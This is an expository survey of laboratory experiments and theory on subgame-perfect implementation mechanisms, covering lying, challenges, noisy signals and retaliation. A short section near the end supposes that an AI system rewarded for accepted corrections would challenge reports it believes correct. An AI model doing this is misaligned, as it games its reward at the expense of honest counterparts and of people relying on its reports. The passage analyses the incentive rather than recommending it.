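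Suppose a player plans to start with red. If the other player also starts with red, changing that first choice to blue loses her 60 points but avoids the fine of 90. If the other player starts with blue, the change gains her 30 points and can't add to her fines. Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated, meaning it is worse whatever the other player does. Once both players know that neither will start with red, the same argument rules out red in the second piece, then the third, and eventually all eight, leaving only the all-blue list. Using more pieces makes each red worth less, so the same fine works better, but it also lengthens the chain of reasoning.

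Sefton and Yavaş ran sessions with 4, 8 and 12 pieces and a fine of 90. Each session had 30 subjects, who played 14 paid rounds against changing opponents. In theory, the fine is large enough to make all-blue the only equilibrium with 8 or 12 pieces. With 4, a red pair is worth 120 points, more than the fine, so all-blue is only one of many equilibria. The results were the opposite of what the theory predicts, since only one list in thirty was entirely blue in the last seven rounds with 8 or 12 pieces, compared with 29 of the 30 lists in the final round with 4 pieces.

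In every session, subjects typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red for good. With 4 pieces, those blues filled or nearly filled the list. Sefton and Yavaş interpret the switching point as the number of steps people carry out. The 4-piece session fits this interpretation less well than the others because its rules don't make early reds dominated, and subjects there may have just learned to match one another.

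Subjects also had a reason to avoid the target outcome. With 8 pieces, two players who both switch to red after four blues earn 270 points each even after the fine, compared with 240 for playing blue throughout. Sefton and Yavaş therefore ran a second experiment in which the target was the better outcome for both players. The mechanism did better there, and more pieces now helped, although the theory still predicted behaviour poorly. This suggests that adding pieces made the mechanism do worse in the first experiment partly because of the target the designer chose.

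### Taking turns does not help

Perhaps people would follow the chain more easily if they could see the moves in order. Glazer and Motty Perry designed a sequential version in which the players choose their pieces in turn, and whoever is last to choose the undesired colour pays the fine. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared it with the simultaneous version, using ten pieces and a fine of 50 in both. In the colours used above, each player earned 20 points for every piece on which both chose red and 10 for every piece on which both chose blue.

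In the sequential version, the player who makes the last choice can gain at most 20 points from red but would lose 50 for choosing it, so he chooses blue. The player before him can work this out and chooses blue too, and the same reasoning applies back through all twenty moves.

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Target outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| Target outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
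| Target outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Undominated play | 95% | 98% |

The last row shows how often subjects got the simplest step right, which meant not starting with red in the simultaneous version and not ending with red as the last mover in the sequential one. Almost everyone managed that, but few pairs reasoned through every step. At first, subjects typically chose about three or four blues, at the start of the list in the simultaneous version and at the end in the sequential one. They chose more blues with experience, and by the last round most choices were blue, which Sefton and Yavaş had not seen with their longer lists. Katok and colleagues suggest that people learn to apply further steps as they repeat the game, which would not help a mechanism that people use only once.

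### Two steps or twenty

If each step of reasoning held nine times in ten, independently of the others, a two-step argument would hold 81 per cent of the time and a twenty-step argument 12 per cent. In practice, people manage the nearest steps almost perfectly and then stop. Under either pattern, a mechanism that needs ten steps from inexperienced players is unlikely to work well.

Aghion and colleagues chose a mechanism with only two steps of backward induction because of these experiments. When both sides knew the value for certain, the mechanism's later stages worked almost as intended. Sellers challenged more than 90 per cent of lies and fewer than 5 per cent of truthful announcements. Buyers accepted the counter-offer more than 90 per cent of the time after lying and always refused it after telling the truth.

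Most sellers counted on the buyer to choose sensibly at the end, which some theorists would not have taken for granted. *King of the Hill* (2016) quotes Itai Arieli and Robert Aumann's view that backward induction applies only to "simple games", in which each player moves just once. The buyer moves twice, and a seller deciding whether to challenge her lie has just watched her make a move that backward induction rules out.

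Buyers with a good worth 70 lied more than 30 per cent of the time, mostly because they feared an unjustified challenge rather than because they failed to think ahead.

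## When players doubt that the other side is rational

A seller who reasons well won't challenge a buyer who truthfully announces "high", because he would lose 60 points by doing so. But the buyer has to trust him to reason well. Backward induction requires players to expect one another to be rational, even at stages of the game that rational players would never reach. Game theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether that expectation makes sense.

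### What to think after a move that should not have happened

Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* proves the theorem again in Coq, a program that checks each logical step. So the dispute is about the theorem's premises rather than its logic.

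The most contested premise is what Aumann calls substantive rationality, which means that each player would choose rationally at every point where it could be their turn, even points they know play will never reach. Critics object that this premise undermines itself. In the centipede game, common knowledge of rationality implies that the first player takes the money at once because of what would happen if she passed. But if she passed, rationality would no longer be common knowledge, and her opponent would lose his grounds for predicting her next move.

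Aumann (1998) describes this objection in *On the Centipede Game* and calls it unsound. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore says that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies after a deviation, and he believes this claim is now generally accepted. He first questioned the backward-induction principle in 1987. He writes that many theorists, including Philip Reny and Robert Stalnaker, have tried to treat the problem formally, with varying success.

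Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann's proof that it does. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both results can be true because they interpret "would choose rationally" differently. In the buyer's game, the phrase could refer to what a buyer whose rationality is beyond question would do after a false "low", or to what the seller should expect of a buyer who has actually made that surprising move and may be someone who chooses badly.

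Aumann avoided this problem for the centipede game. He calls players materially rational if they choose rationally at the points they actually reach, and he assumes only that the players' material rationality is common knowledge at the start. If the last move that play could reach under this assumption were not the first move of the game, the player moving just before it would have passed, knowing that the other player would then take the money. That player could have had more by taking it himself, so passing would not have been rational. The last reachable move must therefore be the first.

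This solution does not work for the buyer's game. Suppose the good is worth 70, the buyer says "low", and her judgement is so poor that she would refuse the counter-offer. The seller knows this and accepts her announcement. She gets 60 points, the most she can get, and he gets 10 instead of the −25 he would get by challenging her. Both have chosen rationally at every turn they reached, and the buyer never reaches her second turn, where she would have chosen badly. Common knowledge of material rationality therefore does not rule out an undetected lie. Ruling it out requires the stronger premise that theorists dispute.

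The seller needs only a narrower belief, however. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, conclude that each player must know that the others are rational at later points, but need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. A seller who hears a false "low" only needs to trust that the buyer prefers 20 points to −25, even if her lie makes no sense to him. The lie is weak evidence that she would get such a simple choice wrong, since she may have had good reasons to gamble.

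### A laboratory test with the value known for certain

Aghion and colleagues ran their main sessions at the University of Melbourne in 2009 with 348 undergraduates, half of them buyers and half sellers throughout. The good was a sealed container, equally likely to have the high or the low value. Ten points were worth one Australian dollar. Each player saw a ball drawn from the container. In half the rounds, the valuable container held only red balls and the other only blue, so both players could tell the value for certain from the colour. In the other half, each container also held a few balls of the wrong colour, which made the colour a slightly unreliable guide to the value. Each subject played ten rounds of each kind and met the same partner at most once in each set of ten.

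Each buyer chose one announcement for a red ball and one for a blue ball before seeing which was drawn, and the computer then made the announcement for the colour drawn. This let the experimenters observe in every round what each buyer would say about a valuable good, even when she didn't have one.

The researchers also tried to give the mechanism a fair chance of working. The instructions listed the payoffs from every combination of moves, and subjects answered practice questions about accepting and refusing counter-offers. An experimenter then read a summary aloud so that everyone knew the others had heard it too.

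When the good's value was certain, buyers lied in 30.8 per cent of announcements about a valuable good. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of these lies but only 4.1 per cent of truthful "high" announcements. When the good was worth 20, 97.2 per cent of announcements were a truthful "low", and sellers challenged 4.8 per cent of those. By the tenth round, the sellers' challenges and the buyers' replies to them no longer differed significantly from the theory. The rate of lying still did, and it stayed at roughly a quarter over the last four rounds.

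With experience, many buyers evidently learned that telling the truth was safe, while others settled into lying. Over all ten rounds, 37.9 per cent of buyers never lied about a valuable good and 10.9 per cent always did. In the last five rounds, 60.9 per cent never lied and 17.2 per cent always did.

### What the buyers expected

In the main sessions, buyers also rated how likely the seller was to challenge a truthful "high", choosing from "never", "unlikely", "likely" and "always". Buyers who answered "likely" were 39.7 percentage points more likely to lie than those who answered "never", and those who answered "always" were 59 points more likely. Buyers who expect such challenges may also differ in other ways. When Aghion and colleagues compared each buyer only with herself in other rounds, the differences shrank to 18.6 and 23.4 points.

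To measure beliefs numerically, the experimenters recruited another 90 people for sessions of 30 or 40 rounds in which the value was always certain. Each buyer stated the percentage chance that the seller would challenge. The computer then drew a random number between 0 and 100 as its chance of challenging. When the buyer's number was no higher than the computer's, she won $20 if the seller did not challenge. When it was higher, she won $20 if the computer did not challenge. This gave her the bet that was safer according to her stated number, so misstating her belief could only leave her with the worse bet.

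On average, these buyers put the chance that a seller would challenge the truth at 30.4 per cent, but sellers did so only 9.1 per cent of the time. They put the chance of a challenge to a lie at 58.7 per cent, but the actual rate was 85 per cent. About four in five buyers were too pessimistic about the truth, and about three in four were too optimistic about lies. Part of each gap may be measurement error, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. When the true chance is close to 0 or 100 per cent, careless answers can err mainly in one direction.

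Lying was also more common in these sessions than in the main ones, at close to 40 per cent in the last five rounds, and it showed no sign of declining. Just over a quarter of the buyers (26.7 per cent) lied in each of the last ten rounds and in at least nine tenths of all rounds, and they told almost two thirds of the lies. A buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers respond to the truth, so nothing she observes can correct her fear, and play can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium.

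### When the truth pays

Whether such a buyer is acting against her own interest depends, as noted earlier, on how likely she thinks each kind of challenge is. With *p* for the chance of a challenge to a truthful "high" and *q* for the chance of a challenge to a false "low", the truth pays if

40*q* − 60*p* > 25.

The table applies this condition to the theory and to the experimental figures. The averages are calculated by inserting Aghion and colleagues' percentages into the formula and are not results they report.

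| | *p* | *q* | 40*q* − 60*p* | Truth earns | Lie earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0% | 100% | 40.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Main sessions, actual | 4.1% | 93.4% | 34.9 | 32.5 | 22.6 |
| Later sessions, actual | 9.1% | 85.0% | 28.5 | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| Later sessions, believed | 30.4% | 58.7% | 5.2 | 16.8 | 36.5 |

Given how often sellers actually challenged, buyers did better by telling the truth. But a buyer with average beliefs would expect to earn about 20 points more by lying. Buyers' average estimate of *p* was above one in four, and at that level no value of *q* could have made telling the truth the better choice.

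A buyer with average beliefs would still have had reason to lie if only one of her two mistakes had been corrected. The left side of the condition comes to 18.0 with the right *p* and the believed *q*, and to 15.8 with the right *q* and the believed *p*, both well below 25. Persistent liars had many chances to learn how often sellers challenge lies, but even a buyer who knew that the rate was 85 per cent would expect to do better by lying if she put *p* above 15 per cent.

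Their mistake also lost them little. In the later sessions, telling the truth earned buyers only about 3.5 points more per round than lying, because sellers challenged the truth more often and lies less often than in the main sessions. A buyer who told the truth a few times could easily have met a seller who challenged it and concluded that she had been right to lie. The worst outcomes differ much more than the averages, since lying guarantees at least 20 points while an honest buyer may lose 25. A buyer who dislikes losses could therefore prefer to lie even with accurate beliefs.

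A larger fine has mixed effects. If the fine is *F*, the condition becomes

*q*(15 + *F*) − *p*(35 + *F*) > 25.

A larger fine makes a challenge worse for liars and honest buyers alike, so it helps only if the buyer thinks a lie is more likely to be challenged than the truth. With average beliefs, the fine would have to be about 95 instead of 25 to deter lying. An honest buyer would then see a 30 per cent chance of losing 95 points, which is more than the good is worth. The larger fine would also let an angry buyer hurt the seller more by refusing the counter-offer. In the theory, the fine hurts only liars, because nobody challenges the truth.

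### Taking the feared challenge away

The correlation between fear and lying doesn't prove that one causes the other. Aghion and colleagues therefore ran four more sessions, with 82 subjects, in which the seller could not challenge a "high" announcement. A buyer who announced "high" bought the good for 35 points. The rules for a "low" announcement stayed the same.

When the value was certain, the new rule cut lying by 15.6 percentage points, or about half the rate in the main sessions. In the certain rounds of sessions that began with uncertain values, only 7.1 per cent of announcements about a valuable good were lies. The rule changed only what could happen after a truthful "high", so fear of a challenge must have caused many of the original lies. The rule helped less when the information was slightly unreliable.

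Without the risk to honest buyers, *p* is zero and the condition reduces to *q* > 62.5 per cent. That is still slightly more than the earlier group's average belief of 58.7 per cent. If beliefs were the same in the new sessions, a buyer with average beliefs would have expected to gain about 1.5 points by lying, yet very few buyers lied by the end. Beliefs may have differed, or many people may be willing to give up a point or two to be honest.

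The designer can protect "high" announcements in this way because nobody wants to make a false one. A buyer with a good worth 20 would lose 15 points by announcing "high". Challenges to "high" announcements therefore don't prevent any profitable lies, but they do frighten honest buyers.

John Moore calls such schemes simple sequential mechanisms. They work, roughly, when only one party's preferences depend on the facts or when the two parties' preferences are perfectly correlated. In the experiment, the seller wants as much money as possible whatever the good is worth, so the contract needs no information from him. If his production costs also varied and the price had to reflect them, the contract would need a truthful report from him too. He would gain by overstating them, so the buyer would need the right to challenge him. The designer would then have to deal with each side's fear of the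 other. Aghion and colleagues chose a setting simple enough for the reduced mechanism. They reasoned that if the full three-stage version fails there, it is even more likely to fail in settings where people would need it.

### Two claimants and one prize

Similar doubts arise in experiments on "King Solomon's dilemma". In the biblical story, two women claim the same baby, and the king has to find out which is the mother. In the economic version, the designer wants to give an indivisible object to whichever of two players values it more, without charging either player.

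As an illustration, suppose the object is worth 100 to its rightful owner and 20 to her rival. Anna moves first and either claims it or gives it up to Bess. If Anna claims it, Bess can accept or challenge the claim. If Bess challenges, she gets the object for 50 and Anna pays a fine of 10. When Anna is the owner, Bess would lose 30 by challenging, so she accepts. When Bess is the owner, she would gain 50 by challenging, so Anna gives the object up to avoid the fine. Nobody pays anything if both reason correctly.

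In this example, an owner who moves first needs very little trust that her rival won't challenge irrationally. Giving up the object earns her nothing, while claiming it earns her 100 or costs her 10, so she should claim it unless she thinks a challenge is more than 91 per cent likely. The honest buyer's limit was 25 per cent, because lying earned her at least 20 points even if the seller challenged it. A rival who moves first needs more trust in the owner's judgement, because she gains from a false claim if she thinks the owner is less than two-thirds likely to challenge it. The harm done by doubt therefore depends on what the wrong move earns when things go badly, which can differ greatly between two mechanisms with equally short chains of reasoning.

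According to Aghion and colleagues, Ponti, Gantner and colleagues (2003) gave fear of an irrational second mover as the reason for their experiment in *Solomon's Dilemma*. Aghion and colleagues regard their own results as support for it. Ponti and colleagues compared two mechanisms on welfare, incentives and how well people learned to play them. One mechanism fails to implement the target when players adjust their play over time.

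Later experiments compared a mechanism proposed by Moore with one by Motty Perry and Reny. Kagel and Elbittar (2004), in *King Solomon's Dilemma*, found that the two were about equally good at getting the object to the player who valued it more, and that Perry and Reny's did better when information was incomplete. Elbittar and Di Giannatale (2017), in *Neither I nor you shall have him*, found that Moore's mechanism wasted less when information was complete. They also found evidence of rivalrous behaviour among players who valued the object less. If Bess behaves this way, she might pay 50 for something worth 20 to her to keep it from Anna, and Anna would be right to fear a challenge.

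How a mechanism presents choices also matters. Hagiwara and Yonekura (2020), in *Implementation in Iterative Elimination of Obviously Dominated Strategies*, tested a mechanism by Mihara against a modified version that uses an ascending clock auction, in which the price rises until someone drops out. The modified version gave the object to the right player more often and wasted less. These experiments compare whole mechanisms, so they are less direct evidence about fear than the sessions in which Aghion and colleagues removed a single branch of the game.

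### How much of the truth-telling is plain honesty

Pessimism explains why buyers lied, but most honest buyers were pessimistic too. Aghion and colleagues used each buyer's stated beliefs to calculate whether she should expect to earn more by lying about a valuable good. Lying had the higher expected payoff in 79.2 per cent of the cases in which buyers lied, but also in 72.7 per cent of those in which they told the truth. Honest buyers had somewhat more favourable beliefs overall.

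Aghion and colleagues conclude that much of the truth-telling came from a preference for honesty rather than from the mechanism's incentives. The exact share is uncertain because the measurement error they mention can make honest buyers look more pessimistic than they are. But the error would have to be large to account for nearly three quarters of the truthful announcements. The experiment also can't show how many buyers would have been honest without the threat of a challenge, because it had no treatment in which buyers reported the value and could not be challenged. The threat may still have mattered to buyers who would resist a small temptation to lie but not a gain of 25 points.

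This weakens the evidence for the mechanism even where it seemed to work, because a buyer in the laboratory may have announced the truth without believing the threat. Firms that negotiate large contracts may be less willing than students to give up money to be honest. If so, the mechanism would work less well for them than the share of truthful reports in the experiment suggests.

A designer could also use players' preference for honesty. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Navin Kartik, Olivier Tercieux and Holden suggesting that if players are known to prefer honesty, simple mechanisms can reach the target with only two rounds of eliminating strictly dominated strategies. Because the preference must be known, such a mechanism also depends on what players believe about one another.

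Maskin suggested to the experimenters that fear of irrational play should matter less when the parties write the contract themselves, because they can discuss beforehand how they will play it. The subjects in Melbourne were strangers using rules that someone else had written. Aghion and colleagues consider the point important and leave it to future experiments to test whether such discussions would make buyers more confident in the seller.

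## When the facts are slightly uncertain

The mechanism can fail even when the buyer and seller completely trust each other's reasoning, if neither is quite certain what the good is worth. Aghion and colleagues analyse this case with the same contract. The good is worth 70 or 20 with equal probability, and each side privately sees a high or low signal that is wrong with a small probability ε. The errors are independent.

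### What a challenge tells an honest buyer

If both sides play honestly, the buyer announces what her signal indicates, and the seller challenges a "low" only when his own signal is high. A buyer with a low signal who truthfully says "low" can still be challenged.

1. She infers that the seller saw a high signal. One of the two signals must be wrong, and hers is as likely to be the wrong one as his. She therefore values the good at 45, halfway between 20 and 70.
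2. If she takes the counter-offer at 25, she expects 45 − 25 − 25 = −5 points. Refusing gives her −25, so she buys.
3. A seller with a low signal can predict this. By challenging a "low" that he himself believes, he earns 50 points instead of 10.
4. He therefore challenges honest buyers, and honest play by both sides is not an equilibrium.

Making ε smaller doesn't help. With ε at 1 per cent, the signals disagree only about 2 per cent of the time, but a buyer who expects honest play and is challenged concludes that they have disagreed. The chance that her signal is low and his is high is ε(1 − ε) whether the good is worth 70 or 20, so the odds between the two values are even for any ε.

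Sellers can't challenge every "low" announcement either, because the buyer would then learn nothing from a challenge. With 5 per cent noise, she would value the good at 22.5 and refuse to pay 25. If both sides care only about money, they randomise in the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most relevant. Buyers still announce their signals truthfully, but sellers challenge 28.5 per cent of the "low" announcements that they themselves believe, and the challenged buyers accept a little under half the time. As a result, honest buyers pay fines and some goods are destroyed.

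Noise can also make lying safe. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar contract for a good worth 14 or 10 and makes the buyer's signal much more accurate than the seller's. If a seller who expects honesty sees a high signal but the buyer reports a low value, he concludes that his own signal was wrong. He then expects the buyer to refuse a counter-offer, so he doesn't challenge the report. A buyer with a high signal can therefore lie without being challenged. Even if the players can randomise, no equilibrium comes close to truth-telling as the signal errors shrink.

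### The theorem of 2012

The main theorem of the 2012 paper applies to any staged mechanism that achieves its target *f* in subgame-perfect equilibrium when the state is common knowledge. If the target violates Maskin monotonicity, some arbitrarily small departure from common knowledge gives the mechanism an additional equilibrium with a wrong outcome. Formally, there are probability distributions ν^ε over states and signals that approach common knowledge as ε → 0, with equilibria σ^ε whose outcome in some state θ approaches an outcome *a* ≠ *f*(θ).

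The equilibria here are sequential equilibria, which extend subgame perfection to players who are unsure of the facts. At every point in the game, each player's plan must be the best one given that player's beliefs. Those beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule, if necessary by supposing that players make very rare mistakes.

The theorem assumes finitely many states, stages and moves, and that everyone sees each move after it is made. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues extend it to some mechanisms with infinitely many moves, because the general constructions often let players name any whole number. They change only what players know. Payoffs still depend only on the state and the outcome, so the result doesn't rely on a few players who enjoy sending particular messages.

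The buyer's contract violates monotonicity. When the good is worth 20, the target is a sale at 10. If the value rises to 70, that sale doesn't fall in the buyer's ranking relative to any alternative, because she already gets the good for certain. The seller's ranking doesn't change. Monotonicity therefore requires the price to stay at 10, but the contract raises it to 35.

The proof starts from the carried-over equilibrium in Maskin's argument. In that equilibrium, the buyer always says "low", the seller never challenges, and the buyer plans to refuse any counter-offer. These plans are a Nash equilibrium whether the good is worth 20 or 70. They are not subgame-perfect when it is worth 70, because a buyer who knows this would pay 25 for it, and nothing the seller does can change what the buyer knows.

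Suppose a slightly uncertain buyer takes an unexpected challenge as a sign that the seller saw a low signal. If low signals are more reliable than high ones when the two conflict, she will conclude that the good is probably worth 20 and refuse. Her threat to refuse, which was empty under common knowledge, is now credible, so the seller does not challenge the lie.

Forward induction, a standard test for implausible beliefs, doesn't remove this equilibrium. The test rules out explaining a surprising move as a deviation that could only have hurt the player who made it, but a challenge could have helped the seller if the buyer had accepted.

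### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that some small errors, not necessarily all, admit a bad equilibrium. The bad equilibrium just described requires low signals to outweigh high ones. If the signals were equally reliable, a buyer who saw a high signal would have at least even odds after a challenge, so she would buy. The theorem also doesn't establish which equilibrium people will play or that the good one always disappears.

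Targets that satisfy a slightly stronger form of monotonicity can still be achieved despite small errors, and other targets can be achieved approximately. Suppose the buyer always pays 10, but the contract withholds the good one time in a hundred. A buyer who values the good at 20 then expects 9.8 points. She would not pay 10.50 instead to get it for certain, because that would leave her with 9.5. A buyer who values it at 70 would pay the extra, because it raises her expected payoff from 59.3 to 59.5. The two kinds of buyer now rank a pair of outcomes differently, as monotonicity requires. But both sides still want to trade when the rules withhold the good, so the approximation works only if they can't renegotiate.

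The inference that undoes honest play also requires the buyer to learn about her own payoff from the seller. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, argue that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. They consider a firm that offers a worker a high or low wage, which she accepts or declines. If the worker knows what other jobs she could get and the firm is nearly sure what they are, the firm almost always makes the right offer, and no bad equilibrium appears. Eccles and Wegner prove that any target achievable with two sequential moves remains achievable under errors of this kind.

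They also show that the three-stage Moore–Repullo mechanism can still fail, because a surprising first move may lead the second player to disregard an almost perfect signal. Their reasoning applies to the buyer's game. If the buyer knows the value for certain and only the seller's signal is noisy, there is an equilibrium in which every buyer says "high". A seller who unexpectedly hears "low" assumes the buyer is lying about a good worth 70 and challenges her. A buyer whose good is worth 20 would lose 25 points if she said "low" and was challenged, so she says "high" and loses 15. The experimenters looked for buyers who always said "high" and found no evidence of them.

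Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Robust Implementation with Costly Information*, require only that some equilibrium, rather than every equilibrium, come close to the target. They also assume that the designer is right about the players' payoffs with probability close to one. Two informants are then enough to achieve any target approximately, even with slightly noisy signals. The informants report simultaneously, earn rewards when their reports match, and trigger a default outcome when the reports conflict. Bad equilibria remain possible. If learning the state takes effort and the informants don't care whether the outcome fits it, there is always an equilibrium in which neither learns it.

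The theorem also affects the dispute over incomplete contracts, because it covers the mechanisms that Maskin and Tirole relied on. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues use a separate model to show why ownership may still matter. A seller can invest to make a good more valuable, but only the buyer sees whether the investment succeeds. If the seller owns the good and could use it elsewhere at its lower value, he can demand nearly the full higher value from the buyer and lose nothing if she refuses. He therefore collects most of the gain from investing. Without that alternative, efficient trade requires almost the same price whether or not the investment succeeds, so he has little reason to invest.

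### Adding a few balls of the wrong colour

The Melbourne experiment tested whether small errors matter in practice. With 5 per cent noise, the valuable container held 19 red balls and 1 blue, and the other held 19 blue and 1 red. With 10 per cent noise, the split was 18 to 2. An experimenter drew a ball for the seller and put it back before drawing one for the buyer, so that the errors were independent.

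The table gives the observed frequencies, with the predictions for selfish players in brackets. When there is noise, the predictions come from the randomising equilibrium.

| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with a high signal says "low" | 30.8% (0%) | 45.9% (0%) | 52.2% (0%) |
| Seller with a high signal challenges "low" | 93.4% (100%) | 85.2% (66%) | 88.6% (62.5%) |
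| Seller with a low signal challenges "low" | 4.8% (0%) | 20.7% (28.5%) | 18.8% (62.5%) |
| Buyer with a low signal, challenged after "low", accepts | 2.4% (0%) | 27.7% (47%) | 30.2% (47%) |

The last two rows show the effects of the inference. Sellers who believed an announcement challenged it about four times as often as they did without noise, and honest buyers began to accept the counter-offer. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but with 10 per cent noise sellers made far fewer of these challenges than the theory predicts.

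The first row needs another explanation, because selfish buyers should not lie at all in this equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues show that the prediction changes if buyers will pay to hurt a seller who challenges them. In the example above, refusing costs an honest buyer 20 points and the seller 75, so she refuses if she would give up at least 27 cents to take a dollar from him. Estimates of how much buyers would give up, from a related experiment, range from 17 to 46 cents.

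If honest buyers refuse, sellers have no reason to challenge a "low" that they believe. But a seller with a high signal who hears "low" may be facing either a liar, who will accept, or an honest buyer whose signal was wrong, who will refuse. If liars were very rare, he would do better not to challenge, and buyers would then gain by lying. Some buyers must therefore lie in equilibrium. The conditions in Aghion and colleagues' appendix imply a lying rate of about 9 per cent with 5 per cent noise and 19 per cent with 10 per cent noise, though they don't state these rates themselves. The observed lying rates were 15 and 21 percentage points higher than in the sessions without noise.

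### Why one per cent was as bad as five

By the same calculation, 1 per cent noise should produce lies only about 2 per cent of the time. Aghion and colleagues tested that level in four more sessions with 82 subjects. Sellers challenged 10.3 per cent of the announcements they believed, compared with 20.8 per cent at 5 per cent noise, but the rate of lying did not differ significantly between the two levels. An equilibrium in which lying falls roughly in proportion to the noise can't account for this.

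Changes in what buyers feared may explain part of it. In the main sessions, the share of buyers who thought a seller would "always" challenge a lie fell from 42.4 per cent without noise to 25.4 per cent with it. The theory predicts a decrease. But the share who thought a seller would "never" challenge a truthful "high" also fell, from 48.1 to 36.1 per cent, which no version of the theory considered here predicts. The counter-offer after "high" costs 75, which is more than the good can be worth, so the buyer should refuse it whatever she has inferred. Noise thus seems to have increased buyers' already unfounded fear of being challenged after telling the truth.

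Sellers still challenged often enough that a buyer could expect to do worse by lying. When sellers' responses to high and low signals are combined, a buyer who lied after a high signal faced a challenge about 79 per cent of the time with 5 per cent noise and 76 per cent with 10 per cent noise. Both figures are above 62.5 per cent, which is enough to deter lying when nobody challenges a truthful "high".

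The sessions that barred challenges to "high" help to separate the two causes. In the second half of those sessions, buyers still lied in 27.0 per cent of cases with 10 per cent noise, about 20 points more than without noise. Fear of a challenge to "high" cannot explain that gap. The gap is close to the 19 per cent that the equilibrium with retaliation implies, but with so few sessions the match may be a coincidence.

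Noise raised lying by 26 points in sessions that began with the noisy rounds but by only 11 in sessions that ended with them, so some of the larger gap probably reflects learning. The 1 per cent rounds always came first, which makes the effect of 1 per cent noise alone harder to measure. This order doesn't affect the comparison with 5 per cent noise, because the experimenters used only the 5 per cent sessions that also began with noise. In the main sessions, lying under noise did not decline with experience.

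### Two AI systems with separate estimates

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that since 2023 learning AI systems have become both participants in mechanisms and designers of them. These systems probably face noisy signals by default, although this is an inference from the theory, not an experimental finding.

Suppose two systems learned separately, from different data, to estimate whether a piece of work is sound. Each estimate has some error, and neither system can inspect how the other reached its own. The buyer and the seller with their coloured balls are in the same position. A system that updates its beliefs well should treat a challenge to its report as evidence that the other system's estimate differs, so it may accept a correction even when its report was right. A system that profits from accepted corrections would therefore have reason to challenge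 reports it agrees with.

Training both systems on similar data would make disagreements rarer, but if the two were equally reliable, each would still be equally likely to be right when they disagreed. The problem should be smaller where each system's payoff depends only on things it knows for certain, as in Eccles and Wegner's two-stage mechanisms. It should be greatest where the disputed fact determines the reward of the system that has to answer the challenge.

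## When players punish a justified challenge

In the Melbourne sessions where both sides knew the value, more than nine in ten buyers caught in a lie took the counter-offer, which gave them the higher payoff. Ernst Fehr and Tom Wilkening, two of the researchers behind those sessions, found almost the opposite in another experiment with the same kind of mechanism. Their 2021 paper with Powell, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, concludes that large fines provoke people into retaliating against justified challenges.

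### A seller whose effort no court can check

In this experiment the seller first chooses low or high effort. Low effort costs him 30 points and produces a good worth 120 to the buyer. High effort costs him 120 and produces a good worth 260, which leaves the pair 140 points to share instead of 90. The buyer then announces a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, and pays 70 points plus three quarters of the amount by which her announcement exceeds 100.

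If nothing stops the buyer from lying, she announces 100 and pays 70. A seller who had worked hard would lose 50 points, so he chooses low effort. This is the hold-up problem, which the mechanism is meant to remedy. Challenges follow the same rules as in Melbourne, with a counter-offer 5 points above the announced value, but each fine is 250 points instead of 25. By backward induction, the seller works hard, the buyer tells the truth, and each earns 70 points.

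The *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports results from subjects who played ten rounds. Sellers chose high effort only 57 per cent of the time. Small lies, such as announcing 240 for a good worth 260, made up 54 per cent of buyers' announcements after high effort and 61 per cent after low effort. Sellers challenged about a quarter of these lies. After 56 of these 64 challenges, the buyer refused a counter-offer that would have left her better off.

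In ten further rounds, either side could dismiss the mechanism before trading. Buyers did so 58 per cent of the time and sellers 16 per cent, so at most 42 per cent of pairs kept it.

Subjects largely foresaw what the other side would do. After high effort, 82 per cent of buyers thought a seller was unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240 or would never do so. Most sellers who heard a small lie expected the buyer to refuse the counter-offer. Sellers who thought the buyer was likely to accept were about 60 percentage points more likely to challenge than those who thought the buyer never would.

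### How a large fine protects a liar

Suppose the seller has worked hard and the good is worth 260. The table leaves out the cost of his effort, which he has already paid.

| Ending | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| "260", no challenge | 70 | 190 |
| "240", no challenge | 85 | 175 |
| "240", challenge, buyer takes the offer of 245 | −235 | 495 |
| "240", challenge, buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

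Once the seller has challenged her, the buyer has lost the 250 points whatever she does. If she refuses, she loses another 15 points and the seller loses 745, so she gives up about 2 points for every 100 he loses.

Fehr and colleagues adapt a model of reciprocity by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger to explain this. Each player *i* chooses the move that maximises

own money − ψᵢλᵢ × the other player's money.

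The number ψᵢ is the most that player *i* would ever give up to reduce the other player's payoff by one point. The number λᵢ measures how aggrieved the player is at that moment, from 0 to 1, based on the payoff they think the other player intends for them. It is 0 if that payoff is at least what the intended price would have given them, and 1 if they think the other player is treating them as badly as possible. In equilibrium, a buyer facing a challenge is fully aggrieved, even though she lied.

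At ψ = 0.17, the bottom of the range of 17 to 46 cents per dollar that Aghion and colleagues cite, accepting the counter-offer is worth −235 − 0.17 × 495, or about −319, to the buyer. Refusing is worth −250 + 0.17 × 250, or about −208, so she refuses. The seller can foresee this. If he challenges her, he ends up with −250 instead of 175, so he does not challenge her, and she gains 15 points by lying.

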